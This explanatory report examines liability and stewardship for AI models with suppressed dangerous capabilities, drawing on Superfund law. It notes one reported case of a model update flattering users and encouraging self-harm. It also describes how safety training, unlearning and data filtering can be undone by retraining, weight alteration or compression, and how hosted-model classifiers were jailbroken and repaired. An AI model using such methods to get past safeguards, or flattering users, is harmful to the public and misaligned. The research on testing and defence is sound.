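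Some harm is too widespread to trace to any one model. Frazier (2024), in *Building an AI Superfund*, suggests charging developers and large corporate users of AI a share of public costs, such as the cost of recovering from a rise in cyberattacks. The proposal is based on a Vermont law that charges companies responsible for very large greenhouse gas emissions for part of the state's climate costs. Frazier concedes that it works only if someone can calculate fair shares, which is "a big if". A developer's contribution to cyberattacks can't be measured in a standard unit, as emissions can be in tons, and a charge based on its number of users would give it little reason to improve its safeguards.

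### Criminals and altered models

Developers can object that the criminal is to blame, not the company whose product the criminal misused. American law accepts this argument for guns, and since 2005 a federal statute has shielded manufacturers from liability for crimes committed with their products. Weil replies that nobody can make a gun that works for home defence but not for murder, whereas developers can build safeguards against misuse. Heron's refusals are meant to stop criminals, so a criminal getting past them is the failure its developer should expect.

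One compromise is to borrow a defence from Superfund, which a polluter can use if a third party with whom it has no contract caused the leak. A similar defence for AI might protect a developer from liability for what thieves do with stolen weights, but not for what paying customers do. It would be too generous to a developer that guarded its weights badly, so it should depend on adequate security.

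Under the Future of Life Institute's product bill, a developer isn't liable if it proves that another party substantially altered the model in a way it couldn't reasonably have foreseen, and that the alteration caused the harm. Routine retraining doesn't count, nor does any change that the developer should have known the release would make possible. Since it is well known that retraining can remove refusals, a developer that published a model with suppressed virology knowledge could rarely use this exception. A developer that had filtered out that knowledge would have a better case if somebody later spent months teaching it to the model, though even that might be foreseeable.

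### Developers that publish their weights

Liability is hardest on developers of open-weight models, who have no control over the copies and can't raise prices to cover the risk. Many earn nothing from a download. Strict liability might stop them from publishing capable models, and the public would then lose the benefits that Gomes and others describe. The EU directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, which covers many small projects.

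Supporters of liability argue that because a developer can't fix published weights later, it should have to consider the whole risk before it publishes. As a compromise, the Future of Life Institute's catastrophe bill would limit liability for published weights to reasonably foreseeable harm within five years of release. Oddly, a developer would then be liable for longer for a hosted model, which it can repair or delete, than for published copies, which nobody can recall. Toner's argument offers some justification for the limit, because after five years equally capable models will probably be easy to get elsewhere. But the limit would also protect a developer whose model remained unusually good at something dangerous.

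Courts would also struggle to collect from a foreign developer with few assets in the victim's country. Weil suggests treaties under which countries would enforce one another's judgments. Tran sees large political and economic obstacles to binding international rules while governments are competing over AI.

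## Is the capability gone or only hidden, and can anyone tell?

Somebody must be able to check that a capability is gone before a regulator can release the developer from liability for it and excuse the developer from most of the retesting. Ordinary tests can't show that it is gone, because they score only a model's answers.

### What refusal training leaves behind

The idea that safety training is a "wrapper" around abilities that remain comes from 2024 work by Jain and co-authors. Barez and colleagues still relied on it in November 2026 when they warned that the effects of such training can be fragile.

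Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Can Native Safety Travel?* that later training for another purpose can overwrite safety training because safety training uses fairly little data and changes the weights only slightly. They gave a model with 1.7 billion weights ordinary safety training and then trained it on school maths problems. Afterwards, attempts to get harmful answers from it succeeded about 12 percentage points more often. Maths problems don't teach a model anything about causing harm, so it must already have been able to give those answers. The rise was 5 points when the model had instead learned its safe behaviour from another model trained for safety from the start.

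Deliberate tampering does much more damage. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models, each with up to 8 billion weights, against nine kinds of tampering. It scored the models from 0 to 1 on how fully and convincingly they answered harmful requests, and counted only tampering that reduced a model's general ability by no more than a tenth. Every model, including five with extra defences, scored above 0.74 after at least one kind of tampering. The score measures willingness to answer, not whether the answers would help a criminal.

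*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of safety failures and how researchers test for them, warns that such results apply only to the models and methods tested, and that some may have other explanations. The 21 models come from only three families. Still, because all 21 failed, a regulator shouldn't accept a model's refusal as evidence that it lacks an ability.

### Unlearning

Unlearning is meant to remove the knowledge itself. In one simple method, the developer adjusts the model's weights to make it worse at predicting virology texts, while training it on other texts to preserve the rest of its knowledge.

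In *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) argue that unlearning suits privacy better than safety. A person's address is a single fact, whereas the ability to make a poison depends on a lot of ordinary chemistry. A model that has lost one recipe may be able to work out another from the chemistry it retains.

Unlearned knowledge also comes back with retraining. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026), inventors of safeguards often report that their methods survive retraining on thousands or tens of thousands of examples. When other researchers test methods of this kind, even the best last only several hundred steps, where a step is one round of adjustments to the weights. Methods that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. The gap between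 the inventors' results and other researchers' results is a strong argument for outside testing.

Some unlearning fails even if nobody attacks it. Before releasing a model, developers usually compress it by rounding its weights to make it cheaper to run. In *Forgetting That Sticks*, Sadhu, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) applied six unlearning methods to a model with 8 billion weights and then compressed it. Where the unlearning had worked well, compression restored a few percentage points of accuracy on a test of hazardous biology, because unlearning had spread tiny changes over billions of weights and rounding erased many of them. The methods whose effects survived compression had mostly changed little to begin with. A reviewer who tests a model only before compression would therefore approve a different model from the one customers receive.

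### Models that never read the virology papers

The best evidence for a more lasting kind of removal comes from *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers at EleutherAI, the UK's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. It examined whether a model that had never read about dangerous biology would be harder to make dangerous.

The full filter has two stages. A program first searches each document for words from a list that a language model compiled from 24,453 documents on risky biology. Documents with fewer than two of these words are kept, and more than 90 per cent pass at this stage. A small classifier, trained partly on examples labelled by experts, then reads the rest and decides which to discard. The classifier needed less than 1 per cent of the computing power used to train the model.

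The researchers trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). One model was trained on unfiltered data. For the model with the most strictly filtered data, they skipped the classifier and removed every document that the word list had flagged, between 8 and 10 per cent of the total.

The researchers tested the models on multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to weapons but fairly harmless in itself. Always picking the longest answer scored 46 per cent, when guessing should score 25, so they dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a harder version in which the model never sees the options side by side, and on that version the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores on unrelated subjects didn't fall.

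Next, the team tried to teach the filtered models the missing biology by training them for up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The models remained resistant throughout, more than ten times as long as models that relied on the best safeguards added after pretraining. Training on ordinary Wikipedia text didn't teach them the biology, but it quickly undid the safeguards in the other models.

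Filtering had clear limits, however:

- **It didn't stop a model from using what it was given.** When the prompt included a passage with the answer, the filtered models did well. An added safeguard blocked this at first, but no combination that the team tried withstood every attack.
- **It works for facts better than for attitudes.** Other researchers have filtered out toxic text without making models reliably harder to corrupt. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that precise scientific knowledge comes from a small number of documents, while a model can pick up rudeness almost anywhere.
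- **Teaching false biology didn't help.** The team tried adding documents with deliberate errors and found no convincing benefit. Some models even scored higher on the test afterwards.

The first limit may matter less than it seems, since a person who can find the right passage can also read it. But Casper and colleagues point out that human experts search the web better than novices, and the same may be true of models, though they knew of no direct test in large models.

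O'Brien and colleagues don't consider 300 million tokens a lot. Anyone who can run 100 steps of training can probably run thousands more at little extra cost. They think good training material may be harder to get, because the collection they used and its test questions cost more than $200,000 to make. Genuinely dangerous material would presumably take more expertise to assemble. Nobody knows how much of it an attacker would need.

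Their models were also weaker than other open models of the same size. Results elsewhere are mixed, and Casper and colleagues report that filtering was ineffective in a test on gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The reason is hard to determine because developers rarely publish how much they filtered or how.

### A filtered model that learned as fast as an unfiltered one

In October 2026, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues challenged this result in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*. They trained two of O'Brien and colleagues' models, the unfiltered one and the most strictly filtered one, on questions from the biology test. Before some of the runs, they altered the model's weights in a way that left its behaviour identical but changed how fast it learned.

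| Model | Accuracy on the training questions | Accuracy on 100 new questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Filtered | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered, altered to learn faster | 69.3% | 54.0% |
| Unfiltered, altered to learn more slowly | 61.5% | 42.7% |

On the training questions, the alteration eliminated the advantage of filtering. On new questions, it cut the gap between the two models from about 15 percentage points to 6. The last row also shows a problem with certifying models by how slowly they learn. That model was trained on all the biology data, yet on new questions it appeared slightly more resistant than the original filtered model.

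Rosati and colleagues write that filtering may have "little to no tamper-resistance effect" once one allows for such alterations. Their experiment is too small to establish that. Each run lasted 293 steps, compared with 10,000 in the original study. They did only three runs of each kind, and results typically varied by several points between runs. They also trained the models on test questions rather than scientific papers, so some of the improvement may have come from getting better at multiple-choice tests. O'Brien and colleagues had suspected something similar when one of their attacks worked on the multiple-choice version of a test but failed on the harder version.

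Elsewhere in the paper, Rosati and colleagues are more careful, limiting the conclusion to these runs and accepting that filtering can still slow an attack. O'Brien and colleagues do not seem to have published a reply yet. The natural next experiment would be to repeat their full 10,000 steps on an altered model. Until somebody does that, filtering still looks like the most durable safeguard against retraining, but the size of its advantage is in doubt.

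### Why ignorance doesn't guarantee slow learning

The paper's theory is stronger than its experiment. Rosati and colleagues prove that no measure of the information in a model can by itself guarantee that the model will be slow to relearn something. A toy example adapted from one of their proofs shows why.

Suppose a model consists of one number, θ, which starts at 0. It has to predict a secret that is either +1 or −1. Each training step moves θ halfway towards whatever answer the model is shown.

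Model A sees the secret once, which moves θ to +0.5 or −0.5. It then sees ten harmless examples whose answer is 0, and each of them halves θ. The result is

0.5 × 0.5<sup>10</sup> ≈ 0.0005,

with a plus or minus sign in front. Model B has had its data filtered and never sees the secret, so its θ stays at 0.

Model A still contains the whole secret, because the sign of θ reveals it, while Model B contains no information about it. A tester who looked only at the predictions would conclude that neither did. Suppose an attacker trains both models on the secret for ten steps, each of which halves the remaining error. Model A's error falls from 0.9995 and Model B's from 1, both to about 0.00098. The models learn the secret equally fast, even though only Model A contained it before the training.

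Real models are far more complicated than the example, and what they retain often does help them relearn. The example only rules out the general guarantee. To promise slow relearning, a developer would also have to show something about how the model learns.

In one of their smaller experiments, Rosati and colleagues taught a very small language model to tell world news from business news, then scrubbed that ability out. The scrubbed model needed about 250 training steps to recover it. The original model, which had been neither taught the skill nor scrubbed, learned it in only about 75. An untrained network still hadn't learned it after 1,000. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the scrubbed model also had to remain good at sorting other kinds of news. But the experiment also suggests that a model with good general training can learn a missing skill quickly.

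This complicates the idea of releasing a developer from liability once it has removed a capability. If a model has to learn virology from scratch but can do so in an afternoon, the public is hardly safer than if the model had known virology all along. The release should probably depend on how hard it would be for someone to give the model the capability, whether or not the model once had it.

### Pushing a model away from a subject

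Developers may be able to raise that cost. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They trained models with up to about a billion weights and filtered out the fifth of the text that was most medical. At every fiftieth step of pretraining, they also used some of the discarded documents to make the model worse at medicine. Afterwards they counted how much medical text each model needed before it could predict medical papers as well as an unfiltered model could. For the largest models, the results were:

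| Method | Medical text needed to catch up |
|---|---|
| Filtering alone | 100,000 tokens |
| Filtering, then unlearning | 150,000 tokens |
| Filtering plus suppression during pretraining | 2.09 million tokens |

The third method took about 20 times as much retraining to undo as filtering alone. For the smallest models it took only three times as much, so the method may work even better at commercial sizes, though nobody has shown that. Active suppression, if it starts early enough, can be harder to undo than leaving the data out, even though the words "suppression" and "removal" suggest the opposite.

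Even so, 2.09 million tokens is only about 1.5 million words, and medical papers are easy to find. When Glarou and Jaggi retrained the suppressed models for longer, they did no worse on medical questions than models whose developers had filtered out individual medical words. Rosati and colleagues' objection could apply here too, since a different arrangement of the same weights might learn faster.

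Filtering is also the main safeguard for some specialised models that learn from genetic sequences instead of ordinary text. The developers of one such model, Evo 2, left out viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms from its training data. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) was designed to measure how well such filtering survives tampering in models of biology, which it reports nobody had tested before.

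### Sampling soil and testing models

An inspector at a contaminated site has a much easier job than someone testing a model for a hidden capability, because a laboratory can measure a concentration and the law sets a limit for it. Sampling can still miss a drum of solvent that lies between two boreholes. But halving the distance between boreholes reduces the size of drum that can go unnoticed, so more sampling increases confidence by a known amount.

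Tests of a model don't work like that. Write *C* for the most a model could do if someone used the best possible method of drawing out its abilities, and *C*<sub>tested</sub> for the best result among the methods that testers have tried. All they know is that

*C*<sub>tested</sub> ≤ *C*.

Trying more methods can raise *C*<sub>tested</sub> but can't show how far below *C* it still is. This is why the imaginary Heron's score could rise from 2 to 35 although the model hadn't changed. Even the 60 answers Heron gave with its safeguards off were a lower bound. Testing can therefore prove that a capability is present, but not that it is absent. O'Brien and colleagues accept this about their own work and expect different attacks to get more out of their filtered models.

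High scores can also mislead. A model may do well on a multiple-choice test by picking the longest answer. When Hossain and colleagues stopped limiting how much tampering could damage a model's general ability, some tampered models readily answered harmful requests but may have been too impaired to be of much use.

The amount of retraining needed to restore a capability is a more promising measure than a test score because it relates directly to what an attacker would have to do. But the figure varies enormously with the test. Filtering alone resisted 100,000 tokens of retraining in Glarou and Jaggi's experiment and 300 million in O'Brien and colleagues'. The studies used different subjects, model sizes and definitions of success, so their figures aren't comparable. Each figure is also only an upper limit on the retraining needed, because somebody may find a faster method. Casper and colleagues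 add that researchers haven't settled whether to measure retraining in tokens, steps, computing power or effort. They knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported the results of hostile retraining before release.

Another approach is to look inside the model. Sadhu and colleagues propose tracing which connections produce the answers to hazardous questions, before and after unlearning. Their measure is near 0 if the same connections still produce the answers but something later in the network blocks those answers, and near 1 or higher if unlearning has broken the connections up. A regulator would need a measure like this to tell removal from suppression. However, a high value can also mean that unlearning has damaged the model more generally, so testers have to check for that separately. The measure also doesn't show how quickly the model could relearn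 the material.

The law would have to treat removal as a matter of degree. Barez and colleagues pointed out in 2025 that privacy law assumes data is either deleted or not, while unlearning comes in degrees. Environmental law is a better guide because it sets permitted levels that can vary with the use of the land. A regulator of AI could similarly require that the cheapest known way of restoring a capability cost at least, say, $1 million for a hosted model and much more for one with published weights. The regulator would have to keep revising its estimate of the cost as attacks improved, and it could never be sure it knew the cheapest attack. But it could apply such a rule now, without waiting for proof that a capability is gone.

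### Hazardous knowledge is also useful

Removing hazardous knowledge from a language model, unlike removing benzene from Love Canal, can also remove something useful, because the knowledge is often valuable in itself or closely connected to knowledge that is.

In Glarou and Jaggi's largest model, filtering and suppression together raised a measure of error by 4.09 on medical questions, 0.59 on biology and 0.16 on other subjects. The increase on biology was nearly four times that on other subjects, and most of it, 0.44, came from filtering.

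More precise filtering should reduce this damage. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) explains that unwanted passages often appear in otherwise harmless documents, so discarding whole documents loses good material.

Building safe behaviour in from the start can also reduce a model's general ability. The teacher model in Shang and colleagues' study, which learned to be safe during pretraining, averaged 27 per cent on tests of general ability. A standard model that learned its safe behaviour from that teacher averaged 48 per cent.

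Hacking is probably the hardest case because it overlaps so heavily with ordinary programming. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether filtering can separate the skills of attackers from those of defenders.

In biology, a provider may be able to keep a model both safe and useful. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the provider could train a hosted model without the hazardous material and keep that material in a separate database, which the model could search only with permission from trusted users, such as staff at a vaccine laboratory. The filtered model's ability to use whatever it reads is a weakness when the weights are public, but here it would be an advantage. Much of the hazard would be in a known place, and the provider could lock the database, record every search and delete the contents if necessary.

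## Can a hazard that can be copied be contained?

Solvent under a landfill moves only when water or vapour carries it, and hardly anyone wants to dig it up. A model's weights, by contrast, are a file that a thief can copy exactly while leaving the original in place, so an inspector who checks only the original will find nothing missing. People also have reasons to want the suppressed capabilities. Criminals, for example, can make money from a model's hacking skills, so they will keep looking for ways to reach them.

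### What the provider of a hosted model can do

As long as only the provider has the weights, it has powers that no landfill operator has. It can add filters, check who its customers are, cut off any or all of them, retrain the model, and eventually retire and delete it. In April 2025, outside testers found that an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to an earlier version, as Casper and colleagues recount.

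Anthropic used several of these powers in 2026. In April it gave a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to a group of cyber defenders and companies that run critical software, because the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic said it hoped to offer such abilities to everyone once its safeguards were strong enough. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that the wider release came less than three months later. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted, to approved organisations.

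The current versions keep this arrangement. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one underlying model offered in two forms. Everyone can use Fable, which has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards. Organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos, which gives wider access to the model's capabilities.

The harmful capability is therefore still there, and it is growing. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports that Mythos 5.2 scored 76.3 per cent on one cybersecurity benchmark, up from 61.7 per cent for Mythos 5.1. On a benchmark of scientific work, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6 per cent and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3 per cent, so the safeguards make little difference to ordinary users there, which makes suppression commercially attractive.

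### How Fable's safeguards work

Much of the suppression happens outside the model. Smaller AI systems called classifiers screen requests and answers for dangerous content. When they flag something, a less capable Claude model answers instead, so a hacker gets only the weaker model's help, while a student whose harmless question set off the classifier still gets an answer.

Anthropic deliberately set the classifiers to catch many harmless requests too, which its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls a safety margin. Someone who gets slightly past the classifiers should reach only tasks that were probably harmless anyway, much as a trespasser who climbs a landfill's outer fence is still some way from the waste.

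Anthropic also keeps conversations for 30 days by default to find attacks spread over many requests. This monitoring has a gap because some business customers can use Fable 5.2 without any retention until Anthropic finishes a system that checks conversations stored on the customers' own machines.

### How well they held

Before the June launch, Anthropic invited outsiders to look for a universal jailbreak, a method that gets past the safeguards for a wide range of harmful tasks. They found none in more than 1,000 hours. One outside partner tried 30 publicly known techniques on Fable 5, using single requests for help with cyberattacks, and none worked. However, the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a short first round of testing. Anthropic thinks universal jailbreaks probably can't be prevented completely, and aims to make them slow and expensive to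 find.

These results are encouraging, but they come from the company that sells the model. Claims that someone has got past the safeguards are also hard to judge. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* describes a hacker who claimed to have done so soon after the launch. Anthropic replied that it wasn't a real jailbreak.

A more serious dispute followed on 12 June, when the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic couldn't check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Researchers at Amazon had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them.

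Anthropic tested other models and found that weaker ones could identify the same flaws. Every model it tried could also write the exploit code. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but argued that one narrow bypass did not justify the recall of a product used by hundreds of millions of people.

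Anthropic then trained a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also flags more harmless programming requests. Anthropic says government testers agreed that the safeguards were extremely strong. The government lifted the order on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. The US Commerce Secretary confirmed the change (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*).

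The episode shows that a provider can withdraw a hosted model, repair its safeguards and put it back within three weeks. But the controls are still crude. The government used an export rule, and there was no agreed way to rate the leak's severity. Anthropic is now drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale would be based on how much a bypass adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work an attacker still has to do, and how easily others could find it. It would help a regulator decide between a repair and a recall, although the companies drafting it would also be subject to it.

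Providers can also choose to relax their safeguards. In August, Anthropic cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85 per cent to reduce false alarms, according to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026). The company continued to block virology and toxicology, so the change may have been reasonable. But at a Superfund site, the operator would need the EPA's approval before making a major change to the barrier.

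By September, Anthropic had found no evidence of a critical jailbreak for Fable 5.1, the next version. Containment of the hosted model seems to have held reasonably well, though six months is a short time.

### Copying abilities without the weights

Outsiders can copy some of a model's abilities without access to its weights. In distillation, they send the model huge numbers of questions and train their own model on the answers. Anthropic says it has identified large-scale attempts to distill Claude, and its classifiers send suspected attempts to a weaker model.

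Distillation mainly copies the abilities that appear in a model's answers. If Fable never answers questions about dangerous viruses, its answers can't directly teach another model about them. But a model trained on Fable's answers could become much better at programming, which overlaps heavily with hacking, without gaining Fable's safeguards. A steward therefore has to watch for suspicious patterns even among harmless answers. Landfills don't have this problem, because the clean water from a treatment plant can't be used to make solvent.

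### Retired and stolen weights

When a provider retires a model, customers can no longer send it prompts, but the weights may remain. In November 2025 Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every model it had released to the public for at least as long as the company exists. Its reasons included research on older models, the attachment some users feel to them, and the possibility that models have interests. The promise rules out deleting every copy, which is the simplest way to end stewardship. In the file for Heron, the imaginary model, the company kept one copy for research and so needed a successor to look after it when the company went bankrupt.

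A retired model is at least easier to guard than one in use. Suppose a model's weights fill one terabyte, or 10<sup>12</sup> bytes. (The figure is invented, since leading developers rarely publish the size of their models.) A connection of one gigabit per second carries 1.25 × 10<sup>8</sup> bytes per second, so a thief would need

10<sup>12</sup> ÷ (1.25 × 10<sup>8</sup>) = 8,000 seconds,

or a little over two hours. If the provider limited outgoing data to one megabyte per second, the theft would take more than 11 days, which would give the security staff a better chance of noticing. A busy model has to send answers to customers all day, which makes a tight limit difficult. A retired one has no customers, so the provider can keep it on a disk that isn't connected to anything. An employee could still walk out with the disk.

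A deployed model is often hosted in several places. Anthropic offers Fable 5.2 through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and Google manages one of the versions itself, so the security of the weights probably depends on more than one company.

Anyone who stole the weights of Fable 5.2 would have something close to Mythos 5.2. The classifiers run separately, so they wouldn't come with the weights, and retraining could usually undo any refusal training. One theft would end containment, and the provider might not find out for months.

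### When anyone can download the weights

Publishing a model's weights has the same effect as having them stolen, except that the release is public knowledge. Casper and colleagues contrast GPT-4o, which OpenAI could roll back to an earlier version, with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model that people were downloading more than 3 million times a month. OpenAI could take down its own page for the model, but it has no reliable way to stop people from using and sharing the copies they already have.

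Suppose Heron's company had published the weights in January 2027. When testers found the new attack in July, the company could have trained a better-protected version and published that too. A hospital might have switched to it, but anyone who wanted help with viruses would have kept the old one.

Each altered version of a model is in effect a new site, with a new owner and possibly a different hazard. Casper and colleagues report that people have already made thousands of versions of open-weight language models specifically to disable their safeguards. They also report that altered open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. Other owners may have weakened a model's refusals by accident and not know they have a hazard.

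Tse and colleagues distinguish four groups, from ordinary users to organisations with resources comparable to the developer's, and point out that publishing a model gives all of them access at once. An attacker doesn't need the skill to alter the model, because a professional team can strip out the safeguards and share the result for ordinary users to download. The largest open models still take a lot of computing power and expertise to run, so for a while the risk comes mainly from well-resourced groups.

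### What developers test before publishing

Since nobody can repair the copies, the developer has to find out before releasing the model what people could modify it to do. OpenAI published such tests for gpt-oss, but few other leading developers seem to do so.

The framework by Tse and colleagues, published in November 2026, would make these tests a normal part of the release decision. Before training, the developer should estimate how much more dangerous the model would be without its safeguards, a gap that tends to widen as models get larger. Before release, testers should try every kind of alteration open to outsiders, including retraining, editing the weights, compressing the model and merging it with another. Auditors need full access to the model's weights and internal workings. The developer should repeat the relevant tests after any important change, such as new training data or new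 tools for the model.

For an unrestricted release, the risk has to be broadly acceptable even for versions that someone has maliciously retrained. Assessors have to assume that someone will undo the suppression of harmful capabilities on the first day.

Tse and colleagues also want developers to compare the model with tools people can already get. If the model adds little to what those tools can do, publishing it adds little risk. Similarly, the EPA doesn't normally make polluters clean soil to below its background level of contamination. But the background level for AI rises with every release. Ten models, each only slightly more dangerous than the last, can add up to a large increase in danger, so Tse and colleagues want developers to review the cumulative trend as well.

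The framework is voluntary. If a published model turns out to be too dangerous, the only responses available under the framework are those that the wider community of users and companies can carry out.

### Platforms, cloud companies and modifiers

Supporters of stewardship can reply that the developer isn't the only one who can act. Superfund can make a haulier pay as well as a factory, and an AI law could similarly impose duties on companies that distribute models, companies that rent out computers to run them, and people who alter them.

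Most people get open-weight models from a few sharing platforms, such as Hugging Face and ModelScope. Tse and colleagues see platforms and the businesses that deploy models as the main places where access can still be controlled. A platform could check the identity of people who download the riskiest models, remove versions that their makers advertise as having no safeguards, and pass on warnings. Researchers can sometimes infer which model an altered version came from, or find a hidden mark in its weights. A platform could use these methods to look for copies of a model it had removed.

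These measures can all fail. A determined person can defeat the tracing methods, and people who upload an altered version of a model often drop the restrictions on its use. People can also move a banned file to another website or share it privately. Still, removing the easiest download could stop some people who lack the skill to alter a model themselves, and novices are a large part of the worry about biological weapons. Platform duties would do much less to stop a criminal organisation or a state.

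Cloud companies could check customers who rent enough chips to run or retrain the largest models. But they may not be able to tell which model a customer is running without looking at private data, and these checks become less useful as models with the same abilities start to run on cheaper machines.

The EU already imposes duties on people who modify models, but those duties are a poor fit for this problem. Someone who alters a general-purpose model can become its legal provider if the alteration significantly changes its generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines suggested a rough threshold for this, met when the alteration uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Stripping out safeguards takes far less. Even the long retraining that O'Brien and colleagues used to attack their filtered models took only about 0.05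 per cent as much text as the original training. A better test would be whether the alteration made a dangerous capability easier to use.

Even with a better test, the law would mainly reach companies that sell products under their own names. It could reasonably require them to retest a model after altering it and report what they find. An anonymous person who uploads a model stripped of its safeguards from another country probably wouldn't comply. Tse and colleagues accept that responsibility for harmful alterations remains unsettled.

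### The duties that survive

Most stewardship duties make sense for a hosted model, while publishing the weights leaves some of them with little effect:

| Duty | Hosted model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Record the remaining harmful capabilities | Yes, with regular updates | Yes, but nobody can list every altered version |
| Name a responsible steward | Yes, with power to restrict the model | Yes, but mainly to issue warnings and safer versions |
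| Restrict access | Yes | Only before release, apart from what platforms and cloud companies can do |
| Retest with new attacks | Yes, followed by repairs | Yes, but repairs reach only those who want them |
| Obtain an outside verdict | At release and afterwards | Mostly before release |
| Reopen the approval | Yes, up to a full recall | Only to affect later releases and official downloads |
| Delete the model and close the file | Yes, unless someone has stolen the weights | No |

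A regulator could therefore approve a hosted model on condition that its provider maintains it. That condition would have little effect for an open-weight model, so the regulator should approve publication only if the public could tolerate the model's risks after someone removed its safeguards.

Retesting would still be useful after a model is published. The developer can use its own copy to find out what new methods of altering the model make possible. If a new method brought out dangerous knowledge of viruses, the developer couldn't fix the downloaded copies, but it could warn the companies that make synthetic DNA to screen their orders more carefully.

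## Can periodic review catch a failure in time?

A review assesses the hazard on one day. Before the next review, the danger from a suppressed capability can grow or shrink, even if nobody has modified the model.

### More hacking from the same model

The simplest way to get more out of a model is to let it work for longer. A model that acts as an agent tries something, looks at the result and tries again, and every step uses tokens. Testers usually cap the tokens to save money. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports the effect of raising the cap from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million on the institute's hacking tasks. AISI measured the longest task that a model could complete 80 per cent of the time, based on how many hours the task would take a skilled person. With the higher cap, this rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours for one recent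 model, and from roughly 2 hours to 14 for the most capable models.

Criminals could easily afford the larger budget. A run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 on two of Anthropic's models and $1.19 on DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. As prices fall, an attack that cost too much when a developer released its model may be cheap by the next review.

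The effect isn't limited to hacking. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks, including mathematics, programming and medicine. It gave them more tokens, let them summarise earlier work when their context window filled up, and allowed repeated attempts. Newer models usually reached higher scores with large budgets, so a test with a fixed budget may understate models' abilities more with each generation. The methods were deliberately simple, so a determined attacker could probably do better.

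The gains vary by subject, though. On the medical benchmark, every model stopped improving within the usual budget. AISI thinks extra tokens help most when a model can check its own work. A model used for hacking gets immediate feedback on whether a break-in worked, while someone trying to grow a virus may wait days for a result. So the hazard probably grows faster between reviews for hacking than for biology. Defenders may also benefit less than attackers. In *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), larger budgets improved results on a set of hacking tasks but did not meaningfully improve them on a test of defensive work.

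Developers' safety plans don't always account well for improvements made to a model after training. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company's plan 25 per cent for explaining how it allows for them. A better record would show a model's score at several budgets, with the price of each, so a reviewer could see what a criminal can now afford.

### Newer models and better defences

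Meanwhile, other models catch up. In July 2026 AISI found that the best open-weight models matched the hacking skills of closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a page of research summaries, put the gap at 6 to 7 months in October. The two groups used different tests, so the later figure doesn't show that the gap has widened again.

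Once anyone can download a model with the same dangerous skill as an older hosted model, reviewers could spend less time on the hosted model and more on newer ones, although the public is no safer.

Defences also improve. AISI testers compared two leading systems released six months apart and needed about 40 times as much expert effort to break the newer one's safeguards against biological misuse. That is one of the most heavily defended areas, however, and AISI found large differences between providers. An older model does not benefit from its successor's better refusal training unless someone retrains it, although its provider can update the filters around it.

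The targets of attack can also become harder to break into. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company and about 50 partners used Claude Mythos Preview to find more than ten thousand serious software flaws in about a month. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, according to Techzine. But repairs haven't kept up. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos found 10,000 critical vulnerabilities in one month* reports that by late May, developers had patched only 97 of the flaws from a scan of open-source projects.

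A repair can help attackers until users receive it. In October, Epoch AI reported that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 had turned Firefox fixes into working attacks before the updates reached users, at roughly $1,000 per attack. A reviewer therefore can't assume that a flaw no longer matters once someone has written a fix.

### Old sites and new knowledge

Environmental regulators also have to revisit old judgments when the hazard has barely changed. Coakley Landfill in New Hampshire went on the national list of priority sites in 1983. In 2016, testers found PFAS ("forever chemicals") in its groundwater and in nearby streams. EPA revised its estimates of how toxic two of these chemicals are in spring 2024, and by September it had concluded that the streams and wetlands posed an "unacceptable added risk" to people who accidentally swallowed the water.

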